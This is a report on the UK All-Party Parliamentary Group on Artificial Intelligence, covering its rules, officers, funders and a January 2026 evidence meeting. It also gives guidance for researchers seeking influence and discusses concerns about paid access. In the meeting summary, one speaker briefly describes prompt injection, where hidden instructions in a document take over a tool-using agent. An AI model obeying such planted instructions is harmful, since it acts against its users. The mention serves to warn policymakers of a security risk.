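# The UK All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence as a Route for Researchers to Influence Policy

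## What the parliamentary group on AI is and how it works

Although it looks official, the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) is an informal group of British legislators who meet several times a year to hear outside speakers on AI. Its members include both MPs, who are elected to the House of Commons, and peers, most of whom are appointed to the House of Lords. The think tank Big Innovation Centre has run its events and publications since the group started in January 2017. University policy offices recommend groups of this kind to researchers who want to be heard in Parliament, but critics say the groups have no powers and that outside organisations pay for much of their work.

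### The rules for any all-party group

UK Parliament's web page *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* describes all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) as informal cross-party groups with "no official status within Parliament", run by and for MPs and peers. There are hundreds, on subjects as different as health and fusion energy. Newcomers easily confuse them with select committees, which are official, hold formal inquiries and report to Parliament. Some APPGs also launch "inquiries", but these are unofficial and carry less weight, according to Lancaster University's guide for academics, *Work with All-Party Parliamentary Groups (APPGs)*.

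Registration mainly allows a group to call itself parliamentary, put a version of Parliament's crowned portcullis emblem on its publications, and book meeting rooms on the parliamentary estate. Its reports can therefore carry the emblem even though neither House has approved them.

To register a group, members first hold an inaugural meeting and elect officers, the MPs and peers who run the group and are responsible for its compliance with the rules. They then have 28 days to send a form to the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards, the official who oversees MPs' conduct. The form that the All-Party Parliamentary Health Group (2024) filed requires a name containing the words "All-Party Parliamentary Group" and a statement of purpose in no more than 50 words. After every general election, existing groups must register again through the same steps as new ones.

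All-party parliamentary groups must follow the Committee on Standards' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023), which took effect, with transitional arrangements, on 16 October 2023. A group must have exactly four officers, at least two of them MPs. According to PoliticsHome's *Charities Suffer From APPG Rule Changes* (2024), an MP may be an officer of at most six groups. A group also needs at least 20 members, including its officers.

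Full membership is open to MPs and peers. The members elect the officers at an annual general meeting, which any MP or peer may attend, and nobody else may vote. Outsiders can join a group in a looser sense and advise it, but they have no executive power over its programme, according to the governance terms of Policy Connect (2025), a think tank that runs several other groups.

Peers may hold any office except chair, a restriction that the Committee on Standards restates in its report on the reforms, *All-Party Parliamentary Groups*. In practice, a peer can still be a co-chair. The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' 2017 *Registration Form for All-Party Parliamentary Groups* allowed this as long as an MP was formally the chair and registered contact.

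The number of officers is deliberately small. Chris Bryant, who chaired the Committee on Standards when MPs debated the changes, wanted a few people to have "full responsibility for the running of the APPG" (official record, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All-party Parliamentary Groups Debate*, 2023).

According to Parallel Parliament's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2025), the record of a written answer in the Lords, a group's chair must give a week's public notice of general meetings and of any other meeting that includes a vote or a decision. Ordinary sessions with outside speakers include neither votes nor decisions, so they don't require this notice, and someone who watched only the official notices could miss most of what APPG AI does.

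### Who runs APPG AI

Members prepared to form the group at an extraordinary general meeting in 2016 and launched it in January 2017, according to Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat*. Stephen Metcalfe, then a Conservative MP, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, co-chaired it until the July 2024 general election. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, then replaced Metcalfe as co-chair alongside Lord Clement-Jones.

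The think tank overstates the group's standing in calling it "the only permanent, authoritative voice within the UK Parliament" on AI. The group has had to form again from scratch after each of the general elections since its launch (2017, 2019 and 2024). Its authority is also limited, because an APPG speaks only for its own members and not for either House.

APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*, its programme for 2026 and 2027, divides the group into officers, parliamentary members, an advisory board and a secretariat. In mid-2026 the co-chairs were Gardner and Lord Clement-Jones, and the vice-chairs were Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, and Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative peer. These two MPs and two peers filled the four officer posts that the rules allow. The programme also lists Lord Taylor of Warwick and Baroness Uddin under officers as honorary vice-chairs,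 presumably courtesy titles since all four posts were taken.

Besides these six, the list of members has 30 MPs and 13 peers, so the group has more than twice the members it needs. Seventeen of the MPs are Labour, six are Conservative, five are Liberal Democrat, one is from the Scottish National Party and one is an independent.

The advisory board gives feedback on the group's work and helps the officers plan its direction. Of its 20 members, 13 are from technology companies, banks, law firms and consultancies, including Meta, BT, Santander and Deloitte. Four are academics, from Brunel, Queen Mary, Sheffield and Surrey. The other three work for the Centre for the Governance of AI (a policy research organisation), the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI) and BSI Group (the national standards body).

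Big Innovation Centre, the group's secretariat, delivers the programme, produces the publications, manages relations with outside partners and handles what the group calls "advocacy and outreach". Its chief executive, Birgitte Andersen, also acts as rapporteur, writing up the meetings. The think tank describes itself in some of the group's publications as "appointed by the UK Parliament". This is misleading, because Parliament lets each APPG choose which outside organisations help to run it.

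The group promises to hold at least six evidence meetings a year in Parliament, where invited speakers present and parliamentarians and guests ask questions. The 2026 calendar lists seven. The first, in January, is on emerging technologies, and the rest cover, in order, AI Growth Zones (areas set aside for data centres and computing), dependence on American technology, young people's views, Britain's place in the world, self-driving vehicles and AI in the welfare system. The advisory board meets on the same days as the March, June, September and November evidence meetings.

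Another seven meetings follow in 2027, on robotics, hardware, human autonomy, education, national security, the environment and inequality. The group's list of themes includes "AI Safety, Standards & Ethical Governance", but none of the 14 meetings is mainly about the safety of advanced AI systems.

The group's programme also includes joint events. On 28 April 2026 there is a session with the APPG on fusion energy about whether fusion could one day power data centres. On 18 June there is a breakfast briefing with the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four regulators coordinate their work: the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator, Ofcom. Gardner was to host the briefing, and Kate Jones, the forum's chief executive, was to chair a panel on consumers' interests in AI. The group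 also holds receptions, typically for about 200 guests.

### The meeting of 26 January 2026

The first evidence meeting of 2026 ran from five to seven in the evening in Committee Room 1 of the House of Lords. It covered horizon scanning, meaning the next wave of AI technologies. The group had set 18 questions in advance, three under each of six headings: emerging trends, agentic AI (systems that plan and take actions towards a goal), artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad human-level ability), multimodal AI and synthetic data, autonomous systems, and quantum technologies. Several questions were very broad, such as what frameworks the country needs to "evaluate, align, and safely deploy increasingly general AI systems".

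Five speakers had two hours to cover all this. The secretariat published a summary and partial transcript of their evidence in APPG AI's parliamentary brief of the session, *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026).

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who had left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist about a month earlier, spoke by video link. He argued that it is a mistake to forecast AI by extrapolating from large language models. He expects future systems to learn from video, sensors and machinery, and to handle the physical world as generally as today's models handle text. He added that his new company, AMI Labs, aims to build such systems, so he has a commercial interest in the forecast.

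He also said that AI assistants will soon filter most of what people read and hear, and he did not want a few companies on the American west coast or in China to own them. He thought governments elsewhere should work together to support open-source AI. When someone asked how an open model would get enough good data, he proposed federated training, in which each country trains the model locally on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. He wanted to regulate applications that affect people's lives but not research, because he thought heavy rules favour the large firms that can afford to comply.

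Viv Kendon, professor of quantum technology at the University of Strathclyde, mostly lowered expectations of quantum computing. The government plans for British quantum computers to run a trillion operations by 2035, but she compared the field's present state to ordinary computing in the 1980s and saw "scant evidence" so far that quantum machines give AI applications a step advantage. She said they might speed up AI training but will not hold large volumes of data even in ten years, so she expects them to work alongside supercomputers as specialised accelerators. She was more hopeful about photonics, computing with light, which may use less energy and in which Britain already has a strong industry. She asked for money for science, engineering and training, and for storing and curating data in the UK.

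Mihaela van der Schaar, professor of machine learning at the University of Cambridge, argued that the debate about AI in medicine focuses too much on larger models and drug discovery. Most medical AI flags a risk and leaves the decision to a clinician. She wants systems that compare treating now with treating later and identify when treatment would make little difference. She gave the example of a patient with several long-term conditions. A conventional model would report a high risk of hospital admission, whereas her proposed system would use a digital twin, a simulation of the patient and their care, to work out whether early treatment would prevent the admission. She recommended that Britain make the National Health Service (NHS) the leading testbed for such systems, invest in AI for designing clinical trials, and stop regulating medical AI as a device that needs approval only once.

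The last two speakers came from business. Bob De Caux is chief AI officer of IFS, a software company whose head of external affairs sits on the advisory board. He described how industrial firms already use agents under supervision, with one proposing steps, another checking them against policy and a third carrying them out. He stressed the security risk of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document take over an agent that reads it. If the agent has access to tools, it can then take harmful actions as well as give bad answers. He wanted a named operator to be accountable for every high-impact agent, a shared British baseline for secure agents, and help for companies to retrain supervisors and protect entry-level jobs.

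Mark Taylor, a partner at the law firm Osborne Clarke, spoke about synthetic data, which an algorithm generates to resemble real records. Truly synthetic records fall outside data protection law because they describe no identifiable person, which makes them easier to share. He warned that models trained on other models' output can drift from reality, and that nobody yet knows whether synthetic data infringes copyright when the data it is based on is protected. He suggested a simpler legal regime for generating synthetic data.

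The secretariat drew seven findings from this and listed five recommendations for the UK under the heading "UK AI Strategy: Immediate Priorities". It said the UK should lead in deploying agentic AI, treat data as strategic infrastructure, build its own capability in computing and energy, lead in governing autonomous systems, and invest in skills and in regulators' expertise. The brief records no vote on these, and the wording is most likely Andersen's, since she was the rapporteur.

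Much of the list of priorities comes from the speakers, including Kendon's photonics, Taylor's copyright question and De Caux's auditable agents. But it omits LeCun's main request, a joint effort by governments for open-source AI, and van der Schaar's clinical trials. It also includes regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision, although no speaker mentions them in the printed evidence. The secretariat reports "broad agreement" that regulation should cover uses of AI and not the underlying technology, but only LeCun argues this in the printed evidence.

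The treatment of AGI is even odder, because none of the five speakers discusses AGI or superintelligence in the printed evidence. The group had put three questions about AGI on the programme. According to the findings, most speakers regarded AGI and superintelligence as "longer-term concerns", and there was caution against letting speculative risks distract from present needs.

The missing remarks may come from the open discussion, most of which the brief leaves out. The secretariat notes in the introduction that "not all points are addressed". The brief includes only LeCun's and Kendon's answers to questions, both paraphrased, and does not name the questioners. Six parliamentarians appear in the photographs: Gardner, Lord Clement-Jones, Lord Ranger, Lord Taylor, Lord Tarassenko and Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP. The brief does not show what they thought of the evidence.

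The transcript contains errors. In LeCun's evidence, "Beta" appears where he must have meant Meta. In van der Schaar's, "agentic AI" becomes "authentic AI" in several places, and her name for the systems she proposes, apparently "genies", mostly appears as "Genius". The secretariat repeated that error in its own summary, calling her concept "GENIUS".

The brief's cover is dated February 2026, which would be between a week and a month after the meeting. But the file is in a May 2026 folder on Big Innovation Centre's website, so readers outside the group may have waited more than three months for it.

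## The case for taking part, and how a researcher does it

Universities recommend all-party groups as a way for researchers to get to know MPs and peers who already care about their subject. The brief itself is a poor reward for giving evidence when it arrives late and contains transcription errors.

### Why universities recommend APPGs

In the University of Birmingham's *Engaging with All-Party Parliamentary Groups*, Jennifer Crisp, the university's head of public affairs, argues that a researcher who approaches MPs in these groups is "pushing on an open door", because they join voluntarily, out of personal interest and to hear the latest thinking. Over 500 groups existed when she wrote, so one was probably close to any given speciality. She thinks the route suits both newcomers to policy and experienced researchers. Imperial College London's policy engagement programme likewise said in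 2019 that members usually form or join groups on subjects they feel passionate about.

Timing is also easier than with a select committee, which takes written evidence for its own inquiries. According to Imperial College London, a researcher can send an APPG a briefing note even when it has no inquiry open, and can invite members to visit. The APPG on Vaccinations for All toured an Imperial laboratory in July 2019.

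According to King's College London's *All Party Parliamentary Groups (APPGs) and researchers*, members often lack the time to gather evidence themselves and rely on outside organisations for it. The secretariat is already in contact with members, so a researcher who wins its support can reach them through it. Lancaster University describes groups as potentially receptive to researchers and says most are free to attend and usually open to anybody, though a few charge or meet in private.

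According to the University of Birmingham, these contacts can lead to contributions to a group's report, MPs citing the research in parliamentary questions, and invitations to give evidence to a select committee. Researchers at King's College London have contributed to the work of several groups. In 2018 Abdoolkarim Vakil, a lecturer there, responded to an inquiry by the APPG on British Muslims, and the group used his work in its definition of Islamophobia. Three other King's researchers worked with the APPG for Creative Diversity on two reports about widening access to the creative industries.

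Universities have an incentive to pick out successes like these. The Vakil case comes from the impact studies they submit to the national research assessment, which rewards them for showing influence. The King's guide is by Giulia D'Aquila, a doctoral student who signs it as an intern to Baroness Bull, a co-chair of the Creative Diversity group. None of the four universities estimates how many researchers write to a group and get no reply.

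Their advice also concerns APPGs in general, and none of it is specific to APPG AI. There seems to be no published guide to the group for AI governance researchers. UK Parliament's Knowledge Exchange Unit has how-to guides, but these are general too. According to *Engaging with Parliament*, a post on Springer Nature's website for researchers, the unit also trains researchers, and its guides cover APPGs among other ways to contribute.

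The closest accounts come from people who have briefed parliamentarians on AI by other routes. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes her work for ControlAI, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI. She estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. In *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament*, Wymes (2026) describes how the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative briefed MPs and peers in small groups at an annual event for researchers. Neither discusses APPG AI, but their advice on talking to members should still apply.

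### The ways into APPG AI

The easiest first step for a researcher is to open a free account on Pavilion, the secretariat's online platform. This also puts them on its mailing list, which is useful because the group doesn't have to give official notice of its evidence meetings. According to Big Innovation Centre's *Individual Membership*, the group's reports, public events programme and directory are open to everyone, and a paid tier adds earlier invitations and recordings.

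The next step is to attend a meeting. Guests register for each one separately, and Big Innovation Centre says they can ask the policymakers questions there. Some events on the Centre's list have been by private invitation only, such as a breakfast reception on privacy held jointly with the Information Commissioner's Office.

Researchers can also offer to speak. Susan Oman of the University of Sheffield spoke by invitation at the meeting on technology sovereignty (how far Britain depends on foreign AI companies) on 18 May 2026. According to the university's *Dr Susan Oman gives evidence on AI sovereignty*, she argued for a "people-centred approach" and reported that small businesses in the regions felt alienated by the government's plans. Her most usable evidence was about the AI Skills Hub, a £4.1 million government investment in training. It launched with 595 courses, of which the government's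 skills agency had benchmarked 14. Press releases promised free training for all, but 60% of the courses required payment. An MP can put figures like these to a minister much more easily than a general plea for public involvement.

A researcher can also send an APPG an unsolicited briefing. The British International Studies Association (BISA) treats a speculative offer of a briefing as an ordinary way to approach Parliament. The University of Birmingham suggests contacting the chair, whereas King's College London and Lancaster University suggest the secretariat.

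Some evidence suggests that the secretariat matters more for the choice of topics. In a 2025 retrospective signed by first name only, Sam, who helped run the APPG for Future Generations, recalls that its sessions followed members' interests but also matched Sam's own, such as pandemic preparedness. When a colleague with a defence background took over, the group turned towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. That operation was tiny, and APPG AI also has an advisory board, but APPG AI's secretariat delivers the programme too.

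A seat on that board brings the most regular contact, with four meetings a year. Two members come from AI governance organisations: Markus Anderljung, head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Oliver Ritchie, UK policy lead at the Future of Life Institute. The academics are David Leslie, who directs research on ethics and responsible innovation at Queen Mary; Ashley Braganza, dean of Brunel's business school; Andrew Rogoyski of Surrey's Institute for People-Centred AI; and James Marshall, director of Sheffield's Centre for Machine Intelligence.

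Marshall's employer, the University of Sheffield, has high hopes of the seat. Its *Sheffield Experts to Shape National AI Policy through APPG Advisory Board* announces that he and four colleagues, who will serve as delegates, will give MPs and peers expert evidence so that research informs legislation. It also repeats the secretariat's inflated description of the group almost word for word. The university is too optimistic, because advising an informal group on its programme is several steps away from legislation. Sheffield can reasonably expect regular contact with a few interested parliamentarians, and perhaps more invitations to speak. The evidence for more invitations is limited to two speakers: Oman, who is from Sheffield, and Bob De Caux, who spoke in January and works for another organisation with a seat.

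It is unclear how someone gets a seat, because Big Innovation Centre's page about the group includes no selection procedure, only the aim of having every sector represented. The list of board members on that page lacks Sheffield and the Future of Life Institute, which are both on the list in the 2026–2027 programme, and has Yu Xiong instead of Rogoyski for Surrey. The web list is probably the older one, which would mean that seats do change hands. Everyone on both lists represents an organisation, so a researcher would probably need their university or institute to put them forward.

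### Whether the agenda has room for AI safety

A researcher who works on the safety of advanced AI could reasonably object that the programme has little room for them, since none of its meetings is mainly about that subject.

Many of the questions listed under the meetings' titles are about safety, although the objection is right about the titles themselves. In its programme, APPG AI asked the January speakers what oversight and international collaboration are needed for "frontier" models, the most capable general ones. For the March 2026 meeting on AI Growth Zones, it asked how the zones could include robust safety testing and adapt to AGI. In 2027, the May meeting on human autonomy is to cover how much control AI should have over people's daily decisions, and the national security meeting on 6 September is to cover human oversight of autonomous weapons.

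One co-chair, Lord Clement-Jones, is also likely to be sympathetic. ControlAI lists him among more than 100 UK lawmakers who support its campaign. The campaign statement repeats experts' warnings about extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

The group seems to lack speakers more than questions. At the January meeting it had questions about AGI ready, but nobody on the panel specialised in AGI safety. A safety researcher who offers to answer a question already on the programme is asking for much less than a new meeting. A new meeting may also be possible, since safety is one of the group's listed themes and has no date yet. Anderljung and Ritchie are well placed to propose one for 2028.

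### A worked example: the meeting of 10 May 2027

Suppose a researcher studies how well AI systems persuade people. APPG AI plans to hold its meeting on human autonomy on 10 May 2027, and one of the questions for that meeting is whether AI systems nudge or steer citizens "without real awareness". This is very close to the researcher's own question. According to the programme, no existing APPG meeting directly addresses algorithmic influence, so the organisers may not yet have a list of speakers on it.

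The plan below combines the published advice with some inferences from the group's calendar.

| Date | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Open a free Pavilion account and join the mailing list | Big Innovation Centre |
| 11 January 2027 | Send a two-page briefing and offer to speak | University of Birmingham, King's College London; date inferred |
| 25 January or 8 March | Attend an evidence meeting and meet the secretariat | Lancaster University; choice of meetings inferred |
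| 1 February | Write again if there is no answer | García Martínez; date inferred |
| Before 8 March | Ask an advisory board member to mention the offer | Inferred |
| 10 May | Speak, or ask a question from the floor | University of Birmingham for speaking; fallback inferred |
| By 17 May | Write to members individually | Wymes for keeping in touch; date inferred |

The best approach is probably to email Birgitte Andersen at the secretariat and copy in the co-chairs, Allison Gardner and Lord Clement-Jones. No guide recommends this combination, but Andersen's team organises the meetings and the co-chairs can ask for a speaker they want to hear.

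None of the guides gives a deadline for such an offer, so 11 January is a guess. That date is 17 weeks before the meeting and eight weeks before 8 March, when the advisory board meets for the last time before May. David Leslie would be a natural board member to approach, since his field is the ethics of AI. The evidence meetings on 25 January and 8 March are about robotics and hardware, so the researcher would go to either mainly to see how a session runs and to meet people.

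**The briefing.** The University of Reading's *Writing a policy brief* sets a two-page limit because parliamentarians and civil servants won't have time to read more. Imperial College London recommends that a briefing note summarise the research, set out the policy changes the researcher wants and explain why the research matters to these particular policymakers. The layout below is an inference from that advice.

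The first page would start with the group's question about steering and a two- or three-sentence answer. It would then report how many people took part in the main experiment, what the AI system tried to persuade them of, how far their views moved and how long the change lasted. The second page would cover the limits of the evidence, such as whether participants knew they were in a study, and any conflicting results. It would end with one or two recommendations, the date, contact details and references.

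Advice conflicts on whether researchers should make recommendations. The Welsh Parliament's *Writing for a parliamentary audience* tells researchers who want to be politically balanced to leave out personal opinions and be clear about uncertainty. The English universities want policy proposals. Putting the proposals under their own heading mostly resolves this conflict, because a member who dislikes them can still use the findings. The language should be plain throughout. García Martínez warns that even the term "machine learning" is likely to confuse people.

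The briefing should also suggest something a member can do alone. García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one parliamentarian stopped her halfway through an explanation to ask what they could do about the problem. The researcher could draft a written question for a member to put to the government, such as whether it plans to make companies disclose when a chatbot has instructions to promote a product or a political view. Looking back on the Future Generations group, Sam also concluded that more specific requests could have achieved more.

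The email should request a speaking slot on 10 May and, as the University of Birmingham suggests, offer the chair a one-to-one meeting. If the panel is full, the researcher can ask the secretariat to circulate the briefing to members and then attend as a guest. No guide mentions this fallback, but it would take the organisers almost no effort.

A speaker should prepare a five-minute version. The January panel was crowded, and the Oxford team cut its message to less than five minutes for Evidence Week. But Wymes found that few conversations followed the script, because some visitors already knew the subject in detail and others were new to it. The researcher needs to be able to explain the experiment at either level.

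**Following up with members.** The January brief doesn't name the people who asked questions, so the researcher should write down the names of members who speak at the meeting. Within a week, the researcher should send each of them a short personal email with the briefing, the draft question and an offer to meet. To find other members who have spoken about online influence, the researcher can search Hansard, the official record of debates. García Martínez uses it to prepare for meetings. She also followed up "relentlessly" when people didn't reply, and some thanked her for it.

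MPs' staff are also worth meeting. An MP typically has three to five, many of them busy with constituency work, and García Martínez found that staff ask more questions than MPs and are more open about what they haven't understood. She tries to end each meeting by asking which colleague might be interested, and asks for an introduction if she can't reach that person herself. A visit would also suit this subject, since members could argue with the persuasive chatbot themselves.

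The last two steps are inferences from how the group works. A speaker should ask to check the transcript before it comes out, because the secretariat garbled some of van der Schaar's terms in January. If a member puts the draft question to the government, the researcher should send that member a short comment on the minister's answer and, if the answer is vague, suggest a follow-up question.

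## The case for caution over funding and access

APPGs are useful to researchers because outsiders can easily gain access to them, but companies can too, and they have more money to spend on it. The Committee on Standards, a parliamentary committee of MPs and members of the public, is one of the best-informed critics of the groups. It began an inquiry into them in October 2020 and reported in April 2022 and April 2023.

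### The warning about bought access

The committee found APPGs valuable because they keep MPs and peers informed and open up Parliament to people "who might otherwise be excluded", which is close to what the universities say. But the number of groups had grown so fast that it was hard to check whether they followed the rules. The committee saw a "real possibility" that some groups existed only because a company had lobbied for them. It feared that APPGs could become "the next great parliamentary scandal", because companies could in effect pay to meet and sway MPs and peers. A year later it stood by both conclusions.

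Company funding can matter even if nobody takes a bribe. If a company pays the staff who suggest topics, find speakers and draft reports, members with little time will probably accept most of what the staff bring them. The members may hear a selection of views that suits the company, even if every speaker is honest.

CIPR, the public relations industry's professional body, has a similar worry. It wrote to the Speakers of both Houses in support of APPGs but warned that they could be an unethical route for lobbying or a way for somebody to make money.

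Outsiders also had trouble finding out who paid for what. Under the 2015 Committee on Standards guide, a group had to prepare an income and expenditure statement only if it received over £12,500 a year from outside Parliament. Groups were supposed to provide accounts on request, but an MP said in the July 2023 debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that half of the 190 groups approached by the news site openDemocracy failed to do so.

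Corporate money is still common. *How UK arms companies fund parliamentary groups* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, investigates the defence industry's payments. In April 2026, Babcock International and BAE Systems each gave £25,000 to the APPG on AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, the UK and the US. Both payments appear in *APPG Register Changes*, in which the civic technology charity mySociety compares successive editions of Parliament's official list of groups. The payments are legal, and they are public because the group declared them.

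### What the rules have required since 2023

The committee thought groups without outside support carried little risk, so it proposed light rules for them and stricter ones for the rest. The House approved the proposals in July 2023. Every group must now publish an annual income and expenditure statement, even if it received nothing, and has 28 days to answer a request for information the rules entitle people to see. The Committee on Standards guide also requires groups to publish a list of their members, including external ones.

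The stricter rules apply once a group receives more than £1,500 in outside benefits in a calendar year, in money or in kind. According to the text that the Committee on Standards attached to its 2023 report, such a group must publish an annual report. An MP from outside the group, nominated by the Speaker, must chair its annual general meeting, and at least eight members must attend instead of five. The four officers are jointly and severally liable for these extra duties, so each can be held to account for all of them.

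If a third party pays for a group's secretariat, the group must name that party in the Register of APPGs. The secretariat can't hold the group's own funds. When officers write to ministers or public officials, they must declare who funds the group.

The rules on foreign governments are stricter. The current Committee on Standards guide, which an MP quoted in a written answer in May 2026, bars groups from accepting a secretariat provided or funded by a foreign government. Officers must check whether such a government is "the eventual funder". Other benefits from foreign governments, such as receptions, are still allowed if the group registers them.

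The committee considered going further and restricting outside secretariats in general. It decided not to, partly because groups had told it that secretariats give chairs and officers invaluable help, and partly because few members of either House supported a ban. The government also opposed a ban, and warned that heavy rules could lead some groups to give up their registration, which would leave the public knowing less about them.

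The first reason is a good one, since an MP's own office rarely has the staff to organise seven evidence meetings a year. The second mostly explains why a ban would have failed and doesn't address the worry about access.

The reform doesn't seem to have reduced the number of groups much, which was part of the committee's original concern. PoliticsHome counted 553 before the 2024 election and only 138 in October 2024, when charities were complaining about how difficult it had become to set one up. The drop was mostly temporary, while groups registered again. By June 2025 there were at least 513, based on the 478 updated and 35 new entries in mySociety's comparison.

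### What the rules leave open

The 2023 text doesn't limit how much a company can pay for a secretariat, or stop a company that pays from advising the group or speaking at its meetings. The ban on foreign money covers governments, so foreign companies can contribute. According to Spotlight on Corruption's *Double standards*, the government had suggested checking APPG funders the way political parties check donors, for example by confirming that a business is registered and operating in the UK. That check wouldn't exclude the British subsidiary of a foreign company.

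A recent case shows how easily the existing checks can fail. The APPG for defence technology started in November 2024 with APPG Secretariat Services Ltd as its secretariat. The company raised money by recruiting "partners", who paid £1,500 or £5,000. One partner was RUK Advanced Systems Ltd, which the Israeli government controls.

The group's chair, Neil Shastri-Hurst, reported himself. As a barrister who had served on the Committee on Standards, he was better placed than most MPs to understand the rules. In his oral evidence to the Committee on Standards (2025), he said he had left the checks to the secretariat, which looked partners up at Companies House but missed the link to Israel. He hadn't thought of the partners' payments as the group's funds, because they went to the secretariat. Asked about the two price levels, he said he knew of no rule against them.

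The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards counted 42 breaches, but the committee found one, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of its findings, *4th Report* (2025). The committee decided that a chair may delegate the checks but remains responsible for them. It also criticised the rules as ambiguous and promised to review their clarity in 2026, by which time the group had closed.

The case involved defence and a foreign state, so it was more serious than anything known about APPG AI. But the funding arrangement is familiar. Outside organisations pay the secretariat, which provides its services to the group, and the group receives no money.

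### Who has paid for APPG AI's secretariat

Since APPG AI began, the support it has declared has come as services rather than money. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG*, an unofficial copy of the group's register entry, lists no direct financial benefits, only services from Big Innovation Centre and the names of those who paid for them.

| Period beginning | Declared payers of the secretariat |
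|---|---|
| January 2017 | Barclays, BP, Deloitte, KPMG, Olswang, Oxford University, PwC |
| January 2020 | Blue Prism, British Standards Institution (BSI), CMS, Creative England, Deloitte, Dufrain, Megger, Microsoft, Omni Telemetry, Oracle, Osborne Clarke, PwC, Rialto |
| January 2021 and January 2022 | BSI, Capita, CMS, Deloitte, Dufrain, Osborne Clarke, PwC |
| January 2023 and January 2024 | Brunel University, BSI, CMS, Deloitte, EY, Osborne Clarke, PwC |

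Deloitte and PwC are in every row. So is the law firm CMS, if Olswang, which merged into it in 2017, is counted. The large technology companies, Microsoft and Oracle, appear only in 2020. Since then most of the payers have been accountants, consultants and lawyers. These firms sell advice on adopting AI and complying with the law, so they have a commercial interest in how Britain regulates AI, even though they don't build the most advanced systems.

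These entries do not give amounts, so readers cannot tell whether a payer covered half the cost or a small share. For most of 2018 and 2019, they list no payer and record only that Big Innovation Centre provided the secretariat. The think tank may have covered the cost itself in those years, or companies may have paid without being listed.

An entry this brief doesn't rule out corporate money. Until May 2026, the APPG on data centres registered its support only as "Secretariat". mySociety's comparison shows that an update then named Google and ARK Data Centres as paying a communications firm, iNHouse Communications, to do the work, and raised the declared value from about £25,000 to about £40,000.

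The last row of the table covers the year to 12 January 2025. Parallel Parliament's copy was last updated on 30 May 2024, so it can't show who has paid since. Every group had to register again after the general election that followed. According to mySociety, the official Register included APPG AI in June 2025, with Big Innovation Centre as its secretariat and Allison Gardner as its registered contact. Readers can check the group's entry in the newest official edition to see who pays now. mySociety's *APPG Membership database* lists an edition from 23 November 2026.

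### What supporters and board members get

Big Innovation Centre also markets the group to potential members. Its website describes APPG AI as a "unique opportunity" for industry and academics to take part in policymaking and legislation. A membership leaflet from APPG AI (2023) offers a free account or a paid "Standard Membership". It advertises membership of a network of business leaders, investors, academics and politicians, and a chance to affect the "political and regulatory future" of new technologies.

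The critics worry about this sort of language because it presents contact with legislators as a benefit of joining. In practice, the individual paid tier adds little to a free account.

A seat on the advisory board is worth more, and business has 13 of the 20 places. At least three of the seven funders declared for 2024 have seats (Deloitte, Brunel and BSI). An organisation that pays for the staff and also advises on the programme has two ways to influence what members hear about. This overlap doesn't show that organisations have to pay for a seat, and the board also includes two organisations that work on AI governance.

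The programme offers only limited evidence for the critics' case. One 2026 meeting was on Britain's dependence on American technology, a subject that Meta, a board member, would be unlikely to choose. Still, bias might be hard to spot from the meeting titles, because its most important effect could be to keep some subjects from getting a meeting.

Speakers' ties to the group are easier to check. Of the five people who gave evidence in January 2026, three came from business and two were academics. Two of the business speakers worked for organisations with such ties. Bob De Caux's employer, IFS, has a seat on the board, and Mark Taylor's law firm, Osborne Clarke, is among the declared payers in every list from 2020 to 2024. The academics were from Cambridge and Strathclyde, which have no seats and appear in none of the lists, so a researcher can get a speaking slot without such a tie.

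Other meetings had a similar mixture. APPG AI's *How can Privacy Power the AI Revolution?* (2025), the brief of a May 2025 meeting, includes evidence from North Yorkshire Council and from Santander, which was on the board by 2026. In January 2025 the speakers included a fellow of the Oxford Internet Institute, a director at the technology company Cognizant and a Ministry of Defence official, according to APPG AI's *AI & Government* (2025).

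Showing that payers and board members get more than their share of speaking slots would require a count over many meetings and a list of the people who offered to speak and were turned down. Even a clear excess would have an innocent explanation, since organisations that care about AI policy are more likely both to support the group and to have someone worth hearing.

Financial ties to the group are also a poor guide to who has an interest in the outcome. In January, LeCun had the most obvious interest because of his new company, which does not appear in any list of the group's funders. Meta, which he had recently left, does have a seat, but members could not have learned about his own stake from the lists and had to hear about it from him.

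It can also be unclear whose views the briefs express. *AI & Government* lists APPG AI as the "authoring organisation" and Big Innovation Centre as the publisher, although the secretariat writes up the meetings. Under the Committee on Standards rules, a report's front cover must make clear when an outside organisation has compiled or funded it. This disclosure matters because a company that pays for the secretariat also helps pay for the recommendations at the front of each brief, which readers may take to be the view of MPs and peers.

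### The lobbying investigation of 2023

Big Innovation Centre has been questioned about this kind of work once before. On 9 May 2023 the *Guardian* published an article about an event hosted by the APPG on Blockchain, another group the think tank worked for. Ten days later the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists, the official who keeps the public list of lobbyists for hire, wrote to the think tank to ask about its communications on behalf of clients.

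According to the Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Summary of investigation* (2023), no one answered the Registrar's first letter. He sent it again on 8 June, and on 20 June wrote to a former vice-chair of the blockchain group, who asked Big Innovation Centre to respond. After a third copy of the letter on 18 July, the think tank promised a proper reply within days. It had not sent one by 10 August, when the Registrar opened a formal investigation, or by 5 September, when he issued a formal notice demanding information. It replied on 26 September, more than four months after the first letter.

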